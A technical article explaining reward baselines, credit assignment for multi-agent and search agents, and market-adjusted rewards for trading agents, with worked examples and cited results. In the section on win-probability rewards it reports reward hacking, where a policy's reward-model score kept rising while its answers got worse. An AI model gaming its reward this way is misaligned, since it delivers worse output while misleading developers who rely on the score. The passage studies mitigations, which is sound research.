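Suppose the starting model's answers average 2 and training has raised the average to 2.5. Then $\lambda$ is 2.5/0.5, or 5. This changes the goal, because differences between answers count five times as much against the penalty for drifting, as if its coefficient had fallen from 0.05 to 0.01. Adding 10 to every raw score would raise $\lambda$ to 25, so the offset that the subtraction removed would still affect the reward through $\lambda$. Taken literally, the formula would also reverse the reward if raw scores averaged below zero while the answers were improving. A fair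 test would give ordinary PPO the same balance between reward and penalty.

Discounting is another exception. If rewards lose 5% of their value per token, a positive offset added at the end of an answer favours short answers and a negative one favours long answers, so subtracting the offset changes what the policy learns. Shen and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.95, but they may have meant a neighbouring setting, since RLHF usually uses no discounting.

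### Rewarding the chance of winning

Subtracting a reference score from the reward is optional, but it becomes essential if the algorithm then applies a non-linear transformation. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that any such transformation is sensitive to the reward's arbitrary offset. If the transformed reward is $\sigma(r)$, model 1 gives C and D rewards of 0.73 and 0.27, while model 2 gives them 0.998 and 0.982. The gap is about 30 times smaller with model 2, so the policy has much less incentive to write the better bug fix.

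Subtracting a reference score before applying the sigmoid fixes this. By the Bradley–Terry formula, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the predicted probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference. The choice of reference now affects the training objective, because the sigmoid flattens once an answer is clearly better than the reference.

Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the chance that an answer beats a reference, which gives poor answers the most weight. Their reference for harmlessness is a polite refusal, and for helpfulness it is the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. In their example, one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

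In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the chance of winning itself as the reward, a method they call Preference as Reward (PAR). They compared it with other ways of treating the score by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model to the starting model, corrected for response length.

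| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-chance of beating the reference (Wang and colleagues) | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The raw score kept rising in training while the answers got worse, a failure known as reward hacking. PAR prevented this, but so did rescaling by the minimum and maximum, which uses no reference answer and does not remove the offsets. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from limiting the size of the reward. Centring also helps, since S-shaped curves worked better in these tests when a reference score was subtracted. PAR's advantage over raw scores was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic, and Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the benefit comes from a more stable critic. A more stable critic is also the most plausible explanation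 for the benefit of contrastive rewards, apart from the rescaling.

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) replaces separate scores with a reward model that reads the new answer together with a reference answer and estimates the chance that the new one is better. The model judges the pair in both orders and averages the results, so an answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5. The paper reports better results than conventional training on internal and public benchmarks.

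They also worry that a critic without access to the reference can't predict the reward well, while one with access has information that the policy lacks, which they expect to push training in the wrong direction. But a critic used as a baseline can safely use the reference, just as the privileged critics for maths questions could use the solution.

### What ranks throw away

Ranking answers removes both the offset and the scale of their scores. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) rank the answers in each group and replace the scores with evenly spaced rewards, so four answers earn 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. They also train a reward model that takes several answers at once and outputs their order. On writing tasks, converting two existing reward models' scores into ranks improved results in most domains, and the new ranking model did best in the majority of them.

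Ranking discards the size of the differences between scores, so scores of 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 0 earn the same rewards as 9, 3, 2 and 0. An answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats, and maximising that share can favour answers that are worse on average. Suppose a cautious style always scores 6, while a risky style scores 7 on 60% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The risky style averages only 4.2, but it beats the cautious one 60% of the time, so training on ranks favours it. With the cautious answer as reference, PAR would give the risky style an average reward of 0.44 and the cautious style 0.5, because its rewards still depend on how bad the failures are.

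Ranks also don't show whether the best answer is good, so the best answer in a bad group gets full reward. Conversely, if all four answers to a maths question are right, a ranking still puts two of them below average.

For questions with checkable answers, Niu and colleagues add a small bonus for rank to the usual correctness reward. The policy can then learn from groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, which made up more than 60% of groups late in one training run. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the lowest-ranked answer in a group of four correct ones gets an advantage of −1.35, however small the bonus is. Niu and colleagues limit such penalties by clipping the negative advantages of correct answers. The combined reward did slightly better than ranks alone on maths and logic, which they attribute to the direct signal about correctness. In groups that are all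 correct, answers are ranked first by length and then by the reward model's preference, so the extra training mostly teaches the policy to be brief.

### What the offset contains

Although the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the offset, the offset contains useful information in practice, because a network that has learned what good answers look like tends to apply similar standards to many prompts. Wu and colleagues, however, conclude that answers to different prompts should not be compared directly.

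Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this by using six reward models to select data. They pooled four answers to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% that each model scored highest. Human raters had marked every answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected sets had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 expected from random selection. They then subtracted from each answer's score the mean score of 12 separately generated reference answers to the same prompt, much as in contrastive rewards. The order of answers within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were for models trained only on pairwise choices.

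This doesn't make the subtraction harmful in policy training, which compares answers to the same prompt. It matters when a developer uses the scores to decide which prompts and answers to keep, or whether an answer is good enough to show a user. Even then, raw scores aren't an absolute scale. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the data kept 26–35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46–60% in a related dataset. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found no difference between models fine-tuned on the two kinds of selection.

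An older study, *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found much worse results. The team, which is not the one behind contrastive rewards, took pairs of similar prompts that need different answers, such as the primary colours for mixing paint and for mixing light. They checked whether a reward model scored an answer higher under its own prompt than under the other. Models with 7 billion parameters did so 49% of the time, no better than chance, compared with about 82% for people. The offset can't fully explain this, because the same models chose the right answer to a single prompt only 54% of the time.

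Developers can determine the offset by collecting comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require both answers to come from the same prompt. If annotators judged whether A is better as an apology than C is as a bug fix, their answer would rule out at least one of the two models in the first table. The paper also shows that, if scores follow a bell curve, answers to different prompts differ more in score on average, which makes the labels more reliable. However, people may find such comparisons odd.

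Absolute ratings can also set the average score for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without a term that matches each prompt's mean score to its mean human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the term raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.12 points, while accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt fell from 76.1% to 75.3%. Standard benchmarks for reward models measure only this accuracy, so they would have favored the model without the term, which was worse at selecting data.

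## Agent teams and search agents

When several agents work as a team, each one's reward also depends on what its teammates do. Suppose three warehouse robots receive the same reward, the number of parcels the team delivers. If one robot blocks an aisle while the others are doing well, its reward is still high, and training makes it more likely to block the aisle again. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions earned a reward.

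### Taking one member out

A difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had if one member had done something else:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(d_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $G$ is the team's result, $a_i$ is the action of member $i$, $a_{-i}$ is its teammates' actions, and $d_i$ is a default action such as standing still. Wolpert and Tumer developed the idea around 2000. One early version, the wonderful life utility, compares the team's result with the result in a world where the agent "had never existed" (*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, 2011).

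The subtracted term does not depend on $a_i$, so when the teammates' actions are held fixed, a change in a member's action changes $D_i$ and the team's result by the same amount. A member therefore can't gain by hurting the team. Giving every member the full team result has the same property, but in a large team it makes each member's own effect hard to distinguish from everyone else's.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this with 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to attend. The best arrangement put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. In a typical run, agents with the difference reward had found this arrangement after 2,000 steps and scored 13.05 as a team. Agents with the shared reward had reached 6.01 by then and were improving slowly. A third scheme divided each night's value equally among the agents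 who attended. Those agents spread evenly over the week and scored 3.25, because none had a reason to join a crowded night for the sake of the others.

A difference reward needs a simulator or a model to supply the result that didn't happen, and a designer has to choose the default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, removed both requirements with a method called COMA. Its critic predicts the return $Q(s,a)$ for any combination $a$ of the members' actions in state $s$. The advantage for member $i$ is then

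$$A_i = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i)\,Q(s,(a'_i, a_{-i})).$$

The sum is a counterfactual baseline. It averages over the actions the member could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one, while keeping the teammates' actions fixed. The members choose simultaneously and separately, so given what each one observes, the baseline doesn't depend on the action being judged and adds no bias.

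### Three robots in a warehouse

In a worked example, robot 1 delivers 10 parcels every round. Robot 2 is still trying out routes and delivers either 10 or 2, with equal probability. Robot 3 either helps, which adds 2 parcels to the team's total, or blocks an aisle, which subtracts 1. It currently does each half the time. Its default action is to stand still, which leaves the total unchanged.

| Robot 2 delivers | Robot 3 | Team result | Minus the average of 16.5 | Difference reward | COMA's advantage |
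|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Helps | 22 | +5.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| 10 | Blocks | 19 | +2.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | Helps | 14 | −2.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | Blocks | 11 | −5.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

With the shared reward, blocking in a good round scores higher than helping in a bad one, even after the algorithm subtracts the average. But whatever robot 2 does, helping is worth 3 parcels more than blocking in all four reward columns, so none of the subtractions changes what is best for the team.

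The methods differ in how noisy their updates are. If robot 3's policy has a single logit, the scores are +0.5 for helping and −0.5 for blocking, and the average update is 0.75 with each method. The variance of the update is 4 with the shared reward minus the average, 0.0625 with the difference reward, and zero with COMA if the critic is exact. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 711 rounds with the shared reward, 11 with the difference reward and one with COMA. The noise in the difference reward's updates also depends on the default. If the default were helping, the difference rewards would be 0 and −3, and reaching the same precision would take 100 rounds.

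Difference rewards don't divide the team's result among the agents. If two robots have to lift a crate together, the crate can't be lifted if either one is removed, so each gets full credit for it. This is harmless in training, which only needs to compare each robot's own possible actions with one another.

Difference rewards are riskier in tasks with many steps. Suppose robot 3 could spend a round removing an obstacle, after which its teammates would deliver five more parcels in every later round. Those parcels never appear in robot 3's later difference rewards, because its teammates would deliver them even if robot 3 stood still in those rounds. An agent that maximises the sum of its difference rewards, each computed for a single round, therefore has no incentive to clear the obstacle. COMA avoids this problem because it leaves the rewards unchanged and subtracts its baseline only when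 evaluating the current action, so $Q$ still includes the extra parcels.

COMA uses the critic's prediction $Q(s,a)$ in place of the actual return, so an inaccurate critic biases the update. Foerster and colleagues kept the critic manageable by giving it the teammates' actions as input, so it outputs one value for each action of a single member. With five members and ten actions each, the critic needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000. They tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, where a separate agent controlled each unit and saw only a small area around it. On average, COMA did significantly better than the other multi-agent methods with critics, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see everything.

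### A Thinker and a Solver

COMA's sum is practical for a game unit with a short list of moves, but a language model's action can be an entire message, and there are too many possible messages to list. Members of a language-model team also often act in turn, each reading what earlier members wrote, so if an earlier message changes, the later ones have to be written again.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates a team member's contribution by removing that member. In its two-model team, the Thinker writes reasoning about a maths question, and the Solver reads it and gives the final answer. In a separate run, the Solver answers the question alone. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the Solver's solo reward. The Solver doesn't see the Thinker's message in the solo run, so the solo reward is an action-independent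 baseline for the Thinker. The Solver can't be removed in the same way, because the team would have no answer, so its reward combines the team and solo results.

The table compares this method, CCPO, with a shared reward. Both were used with GRPO, and the figures are accuracies on two maths benchmarks.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
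| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Across the benchmarks, CCPO was ahead in 13 of 18 comparisons. But each result comes from a single run, and AMC23 has only 40 questions, so the large score changes on it amount to four to six answers. With another training algorithm, GSPO, CCPO gained 1.4 points on MATH500 for one team and lost 2.6 and 0.2 points for two others. CCPO also needs extra runs and extra calls to the answer checker, and the comparison didn't equalize total computing power.

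It is also unclear why the subtraction should help the Thinker. GRPO already subtracts the mean reward of several runs on the same question, so a single solo result subtracted from every run in the group would cancel out. If each run has its own solo result, the subtraction adds noise. On a question that the team solves 60% of the time and the Solver alone solves 50% of the time, the variance of the credit rises from 0.24 to 0.49.

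Li and colleagues argue that CCPO discourages free-riding because a Thinker that contributes nothing gets no credit. But a Thinker whose message makes no difference to the answer also has an average update of zero under the shared reward. Any gain probably comes from other parts of the design, such as the Solver's combined reward or the reshaping of the Thinker's credit before GRPO normalises it.

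### Replaying from the transcript

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, keep the member and replace its message. Their method, C3, judges a message as follows:

1. Save the team's transcript up to the point where the message begins.
2. Have the same member write several alternative messages from there.
3. Insert each alternative and let the rest of the team finish the task, once or several times.
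4. Average the final rewards for each alternative and subtract the mean for the other alternatives.

This is the leave-one-out baseline from the maths questions, applied to one message in the middle of a team's work. It gives an unbiased estimate if the transcript contains everything that affects what happens next, which is true when every member reads only the question, fixed instructions and earlier messages. If the team uses tools or a memory, the system also has to record and restore their state, or resample their random parts.

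*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) catalogues 84 works as of May 2026, only one of which, C3, explicitly estimates the counterfactual value of single messages.

The replays provide a direct check on a critic. In a two-member team, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using 4 replays of each and compared this ranking with one based on 16 fresh replays. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two rankings that each used 16 replays. A critic trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data didn't close the gap.

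They then trained the team with C3 and two alternatives: MAPPO, which uses a critic, and MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same group-based score. Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on MATH500 was 82.8% with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 69.3% with MAPPO. On two easier benchmarks, C3 and MAGRPO were within 0.2 points of each other. All these answers were limited to 512 tokens, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish in time. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2.

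Replaying generates less text than complete runs because the team rewrites only what comes after the message. Eight complete runs of a two-member team produce 16 messages, while C3 wrote 10, with two first messages and four replies to each. In the longer setting, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

C3 has more trouble ranking alternative messages in longer chains. The first of ten messages has little influence on the final answer, so the differences between its alternatives are small compared with the noise in C3's estimate. For a fixed number of replays at one point, that noise depends on how much the final reward varies and not directly on the number of members. Chen and colleagues split the replays of each opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. The correlation was 0.64 for a team of two and 0.01 for a chain of ten. Based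 on their variance figures, the chain of ten would need roughly 100 replays per alternative in each half to match the team of two, and they used two. A longer chain also spreads a fixed budget over more messages, and eight replays aren't enough to try two alternatives for each of five messages.

Chen and colleagues criticise CCPO's approach because deleting a message measures the value of having the member at all rather than the value of what it wrote. They say this biases the credit, and that more runs can't remove the bias. But the bias is the same for every message the member could have written at that point, so it doesn't bias the average policy update. It does matter if a developer compares credit between members, for instance to decide which one to replace.

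### One baseline for different jobs

Even without counterfactuals, a team's baseline can be wrong for some of its members. Suppose a team attempts the same question eight times. The first model succeeds alone in six runs and calls a repair model in the other two, one of which succeeds. The team's mean reward is 0.875, but the mean over the runs that involve the repair model is 0.5.

If GRPO normalises every reward with the team's mean and standard deviation, the repair model gets an advantage of +0.38 for its success and −2.65 for its failure. With its own mean and standard deviation, it would get +1 and −1. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that using the team's figures multiplies the mean squared size of a member's update by about

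$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the team's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are those of member $k$. For the repair model, the factor is 3.6. The formula assumes that the size of a score is nearly unrelated to the reward.

One method gives each agent in a team its own reward mean and standard deviation. Its reported gains over ordinary GRPO in average accuracy over 16 attempts are 5.6% on maths and 15.2% on search tasks. It also reportedly leads to far fewer sudden jumps in the size of the updates.

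The team's mean was mostly a noisy baseline rather than a biased one, because the repair model doesn't decide whether the first model calls it. Giving the repair model its own mean works like using a state-dependent baseline. Dividing by separate standard deviations also changes how much each job counts when the members share one network. Members that seldom act have too little data for a separate mean. If only one of the eight runs had called the repair model, and only once, the repair model's mean would equal its own reward, and it would learn nothing from the question.

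### One decision and the luck that follows

Similarly, when a single agent takes several steps, the reward that follows an early step also depends on its later choices. A search agent answers a question by sending queries to a search engine, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. It gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right. The agent can fail after a good first query because it misread a page three steps later, and it can also succeed despite a useless query.

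One remedy is to estimate the value of a state by running fresh continuations from it, as VinePPO does (Kazemnejad et al., 2024). The credit for a step is the average reward of continuations that start just after it, minus the average reward of those that start just before it. This method needs no critic, but its estimates are very noisy when it uses only a few continuations.

Suppose query A leads to a right answer 55% of the time and query B 45% of the time. Run the episode once with each query and take the difference in reward. If the runs are independent, the difference has a variance of

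$$0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.495.$$

The true difference is only 0.10. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.05, the agent needs $0.495/0.05^2 = 198$ pairs of runs. Nearly all the noise comes from what happens after the query.

### Common random numbers

People who run simulations have an old solution, which is to use the same random numbers in both runs. To compare two layouts for a bank, for example, they send the same simulated customers through each. The variance of a difference is

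$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

so anything that makes both runs succeed or fail together reduces it. Glasserman and Yao studied when this works in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (1992). In reinforcement learning, Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, used a simulator that has no random number generator of its own and has to be given its random numbers from outside. Once those numbers are fixed, every action has a definite result, and a search for the best policy can compare all candidates under the same conditions.

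Suppose that with shared random numbers, query A succeeds where B fails in 12% of pairs, and B succeeds where A fails in 2%.

| | Independent runs | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 24.75% | 43% |
| Only A succeeds | 30.25% | 12% |
| Only B succeeds | 20.25% | 2% |
| Both fail | 24.75% | 43% |
| Average difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.495 | 0.13 |
| Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.05 | 198 | 52 |

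Each difference is 1, 0 or −1, so its variance is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the average difference. This gives 0.505 − 0.01 = 0.495 for independent runs and 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13 for runs that share random numbers. Sharing random numbers leaves the average difference at 0.10 because it doesn't change either run's chance of success.

Shared random numbers help more with smaller effects if the two runs in a pair disagree less often as their queries become more alike. Suppose A succeeds 50.5% of the time and B 49.5%, and the estimated difference must have a standard error of 0.005. Independent runs need about 20,000 pairs. If shared random numbers reduce disagreements so that only A succeeds in 1.2% of pairs and only B succeeds in 0.2%, 556 pairs are enough.

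Sharing can also increase the variance, as it did with the two sailing routes. If the random events that help A always hurt B, the two runs have opposite outcomes every time, the variance rises to 0.99, and the agent needs 396 pairs. For two similar queries, most of the later random events probably affect both runs in the same way.

If the agent draws the alternative query from its own policy, the reward from the rerun is also the same kind of baseline as the one for server jobs, with later random numbers in place of later arrivals.

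### TWICE

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, October 2026) applies common random numbers to search agents with a method called TWICE. It is a single preprint, and its authors list affiliations at Sheffield, Carnegie Mellon and Michigan. One web search for its title and authors found no page about it, and there is no known replication. Its results are provisional, but the argument for sharing random numbers rests on the older theory.

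A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. One exact way to do this is to add a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each possible token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. If a second run uses the same random numbers and has nearly the same probabilities, it will usually pick the same token.

In TWICE, the agent draws an alternative query for one turn with fresh random numbers, then reuses the original run's random numbers for everything after it. If the new query were two tokens longer than the old one, every later token would get the wrong random numbers. To prevent this, TWICE labels each random number with the episode, the turn, the line and the position in the line, so the numbers match again from the start of the next turn. To credit the turn with the changed query, TWICE adds the difference in reward between the two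 runs to the usual GRPO advantage.

The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. CRR reruns an episode once with independent randomness, and AT²PO compares branches that share the same beginning.

| Method | Tokens generated relative to GRPO | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 37.4% | 42.0% |
| GRPO with twice as many runs | 2.0 | 38.1% | 42.7% |
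| AT²PO | 1.0 | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| VinePPO | 3.2 | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| CRR | 1.7 | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| TWICE | 1.7 | 42.7% | 46.5% |

The fairest test of the shared random numbers compares TWICE with an otherwise identical version that used independent ones. That version scored 41.2% with the smaller model, so sharing accounts for 1.5 points of TWICE's 5.3-point gain over GRPO. AT²PO came within 1.7 points of TWICE while using about 40% fewer tokens.

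Surio and colleagues also measured how well the paired runs matched. On average, sharing randomness left 43% of the variance of independent runs, compared with 26% in the example of queries A and B. At 43%, the number of pairs needed would fall from 198 to about 85. When the runs shared one random seed for the whole episode instead of using the labels, 71% of the variance remained. In line with the theory, sharing helped most for decisions that made little difference to the outcome and least for decisions that made a large difference.

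Surio and colleagues report that credit had the wrong sign for 6.9% of the decisions that mattered with TWICE, compared with 21.7% with CRR. Ties make this result look better than it is. Pairs with shared random numbers often tie, and a tie gives no credit, so it can't have the wrong sign. In training, 71% of pairs tied with TWICE, 7% had the wrong sign and 22% had the right sign. With CRR, the figures were 48%, 22% and 30%. Among the pairs that didn't tie, 24% had the wrong sign with TWICE and 42% with CRR, which is still a clear improvement but much less than threefold.

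### What a rerun needs

Shared random numbers control only the agent's own choices, so the tools must also respond in the same way for both runs to have the same luck throughout. Searches over a fixed set of documents do this, and so do many simulators. A live search engine may return different pages a minute later, so the developer has to cache its results, but a new query has no cached result. When Surio and colleagues replaced 30% of the retrieved passages at random, sharing random numbers left 64% of the variance instead of 43%. The credit stayed unbiased, and TWICE still beat CRR by 1.7 points.

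Any rerun, with or without shared random numbers, also has to start with the environment in the state it was in at that point of the original run, because going back to an earlier line of the transcript doesn't undo a sent email or a database change. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, shows how the transcript alone can mislead. Suppose a hidden switch is on half the time, and the agent presses a button exactly when the switch is on and always succeeds. The transcripts would look the same if pressing were necessary when the switch is on, which would make it helpful on average, or if pressing would cause a failure when the switch is off, which would make it harmful on average. No analysis of the transcripts can therefore determine whether pressing helps or hurts on average.

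Even when a rerun is possible, long episodes make it expensive. Rerunning each decision once in an episode of 10 equally long turns takes 55 extra turns, or 5.5 times the original episode. With 50 turns, it takes 25.5 times. TWICE therefore reruns only some decisions, each with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{predicted chance of disagreement}}{\text{cost of the rerun}}},$$

and scales up the credit from rarely chosen ones to avoid bias. A decision that costs four times as much to rerun is chosen half as often. In the experiments, the agent made at most four searches per question in the main tests and eight in any of them, far fewer than an agent that works on a research task for hours.

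## Trading agents and rising markets

An agent that manages a portfolio can't move the stock market, but it chooses how much of its money to invest there. A rising market therefore adds more to the reward of an agent that holds more stock. In the mobile network, the exogenous part of the reward was the same for every action, so subtraction removed it. Here, the market's return is multiplied by the amount of stock the agent holds, so subtraction alone doesn't remove the market's effect.

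Let $m$ be the market's return, $e$ the agent's exposure (the share of its money in the market) and $k$ what the agent adds by picking better stocks than average. If cash earns nothing, the agent's return is

$$R = e\,m + k.$$

Agent A is fully invested and has no skill. Agent B keeps half its money in cash and adds 2 points through skill. The table gives both agents' scores in a market that rises 10% and in one that falls 10%.

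| Measure | A, market +10% | B, market +10% | A, market −10% | B, market −10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw return | +10 | +7 | −10 | −3 |
| Return minus the index | 0 | −3 | 0 | +7 |
| Return minus exposure times the market's move | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Raw return ranks A first when the market rises and B first when it falls. Subtracting the index shifts both agents' scores by the same amount, so the ranking and the gap stay the same. In the falling market, B beats the index by 7 points, but 5 of those come from holding cash. Only the last row gives the same result in both markets.

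### The incentive that survives subtraction

With the index subtracted, the reward is $(e-1)m + k$. An extra unit of exposure is still worth $m$, exactly as before.

A better baseline doesn't help either. Suppose the agent has no skill and chooses between half and full exposure with equal probability. If the market returns $m$, the agent's average reward is $0.75m$, and subtracting that leaves $+0.25m$ for full exposure and $-0.25m$ for half. Multiplying these by their scores of +0.5 and −0.5 gives an update of $0.125m$ for either choice. The policy therefore moves towards full exposure in every rising month and towards cash in every falling one, because the market determines which action was better, as the wind did for the two sailing routes. An agent trained on years in which the market mostly rose will learn to hold more stock.

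Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, define an "alpha reward" as the agent's return minus the return from buying and holding the asset. They prove that this reward has the same best policies as raw return if the agent is too small to affect prices. They also describe the subtraction as a way to reduce variance, but it does so only if the agent owns the asset most of the time. Their agents can be long (own the asset), flat (hold cash) or short (bet on a fall). If the asset's return is $m$, these positions earn roughly $m$, 0 and $-m$. After the subtraction, the rewards become 0, $-m$ and $-2m$. For an agent that picks all three equally often, the mean squared reward rises 2.5-fold.

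Four algorithms were trained and then tested from August 2025 to April 2026. DDPG, which did best on the test data, returned 55.0% on Tesla shares, compared with 16.5% for holding them. On Bitcoin it returned 1.6% while the price fell 34.3%. An agent that stayed in cash would have beaten holding Bitcoin by 34 points, almost as much as DDPG's 36.

### Alpha and beta

Finance has names for the two parts of a return. Beta measures how much a portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and alpha is the average return that this exposure doesn't explain. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, estimate both with the standard regression

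$$R_s - R_f = \alpha + \beta\,(R_m - R_f) + \varepsilon,$$

where $R_s$ is the strategy's return, $R_m$ the market's, $R_f$ the return on a risk-free asset and $\varepsilon$ the unexplained remainder. Beta need not equal the share of money in stocks. A fully invested portfolio of volatile companies can have a beta of 1.5, and would then tend to gain 15% when the market gains 10%.

Besides following the market, small-company stocks tend to rise and fall together, as do growth stocks and recent winners. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) therefore uses four factors: the market, company size, growth and momentum (the lead of recent winners over recent losers). An agent that only buys last year's winners may have alpha in the one-factor regression but none in the four-factor regression.

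Subtracting the agent's exposure times the market's move from a training reward changes the agent's goal, because the subtracted term depends on its actions. The change is deliberate here. Only $k$ remains in the formula for $R$, so the agent no longer gains by increasing its exposure. But it also gets no credit for good timing. Suppose an agent is fully invested while the market rises 10%, then moves to cash before it falls 10%. Subtracting its current exposure times the market's move leaves zero in each period. A regression over both periods gives a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of 5 points per period, so the timing counts as skill. Designers have to decide whether choosing when to be in the market is part of the agent's job.

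### Rewards in use

Many trading agents train on profit. *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020) trains its agent this way, although its stated aim is a high Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), the reward is exposure times the asset's next return, minus trading costs, all divided by recent volatility. The agent also receives a penalty for exposure during crashes.

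*Trading-R1* (2025) subtracts the market's return at a more useful point, before the agent's choice multiplies the result. It trains a language model to rate a stock from −2 to 2, and the reward depends on how well the rating matches the stock's return minus the market's. A buy rating for a stock that gains 8% while the market gains 10% therefore counts as a mistake. Some market exposure can still earn a reward, because a stock with a beta of 1.5 tends to beat a rising index.

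*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) subtracts the index's return, adjusts for risk and adds a penalty for correlation between the portfolio and the index. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the exposure. A portfolio held entirely in an index fund has a correlation of 1 with the index, and so does one split evenly between the fund and cash.

The Sharpe ratio also doesn't depend on the amount invested, because adding cash reduces the average return above cash and the volatility by the same proportion. If the market averages 6% a year above cash with a volatility of 18%, any mixture of an index fund and cash has a ratio of 0.33. Half exposure plus a steady 2% from skill has a ratio of 0.56. The ratio would rank B above A, but it still gives an unskilled agent the market's ratio, which can be very high in a good year.

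A Sharpe ratio describes a whole period, while a learning agent needs a reward at every step. Moody and Saffell's work around 2000 used a version for single steps, the differential Sharpe ratio. It keeps a running average $A$ of returns and a running average $B$ of squared returns, and rewards each new return $R_t$ by how much it would move the ratio:

$$D_t = \frac{B\,(R_t-A) - \tfrac{1}{2}A\,(R_t^2-B)}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}}.$$

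According to *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021), Moody and Saffell got more consistent results with this reward than with profit for an agent that trades both long and short. *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent* (2022) points out that the reward can penalise unusually large gains. When $A$ is positive, the reward peaks at a return of $B/A$ and falls beyond it. With an average daily return of 0.1% and a volatility of 1%, the peak is at about 10%, so a 15% gain gets a lower reward than a 10% gain.

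### Tests against holding the market

Developers of language-model traders have often reported returns well above the market's, usually over a few months and a handful of stocks. FINSABER, a testing system by Li, Kim and colleagues, covers two decades and includes companies that were later delisted. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) and *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) test models on recent months that their training data could not have covered.

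| Test | Period | Comparison portfolio | Agents' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, FINSABER | 2004–2024 | Holding randomly chosen S&P 500 stocks, 6.7% a year | Two language-model agents, −0.1% and 4.5% a year; four reinforcement-learning agents, 1.4–3.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, StockBench | March–June 2025 | Equal holdings of 20 large US stocks, +0.4% | 13 models, −2.8% to +2.5% |
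| Yu and colleagues, LiveTradeBench | August–October 2025 | None in the table of results | 21 models, +1.8% to +6.3% |
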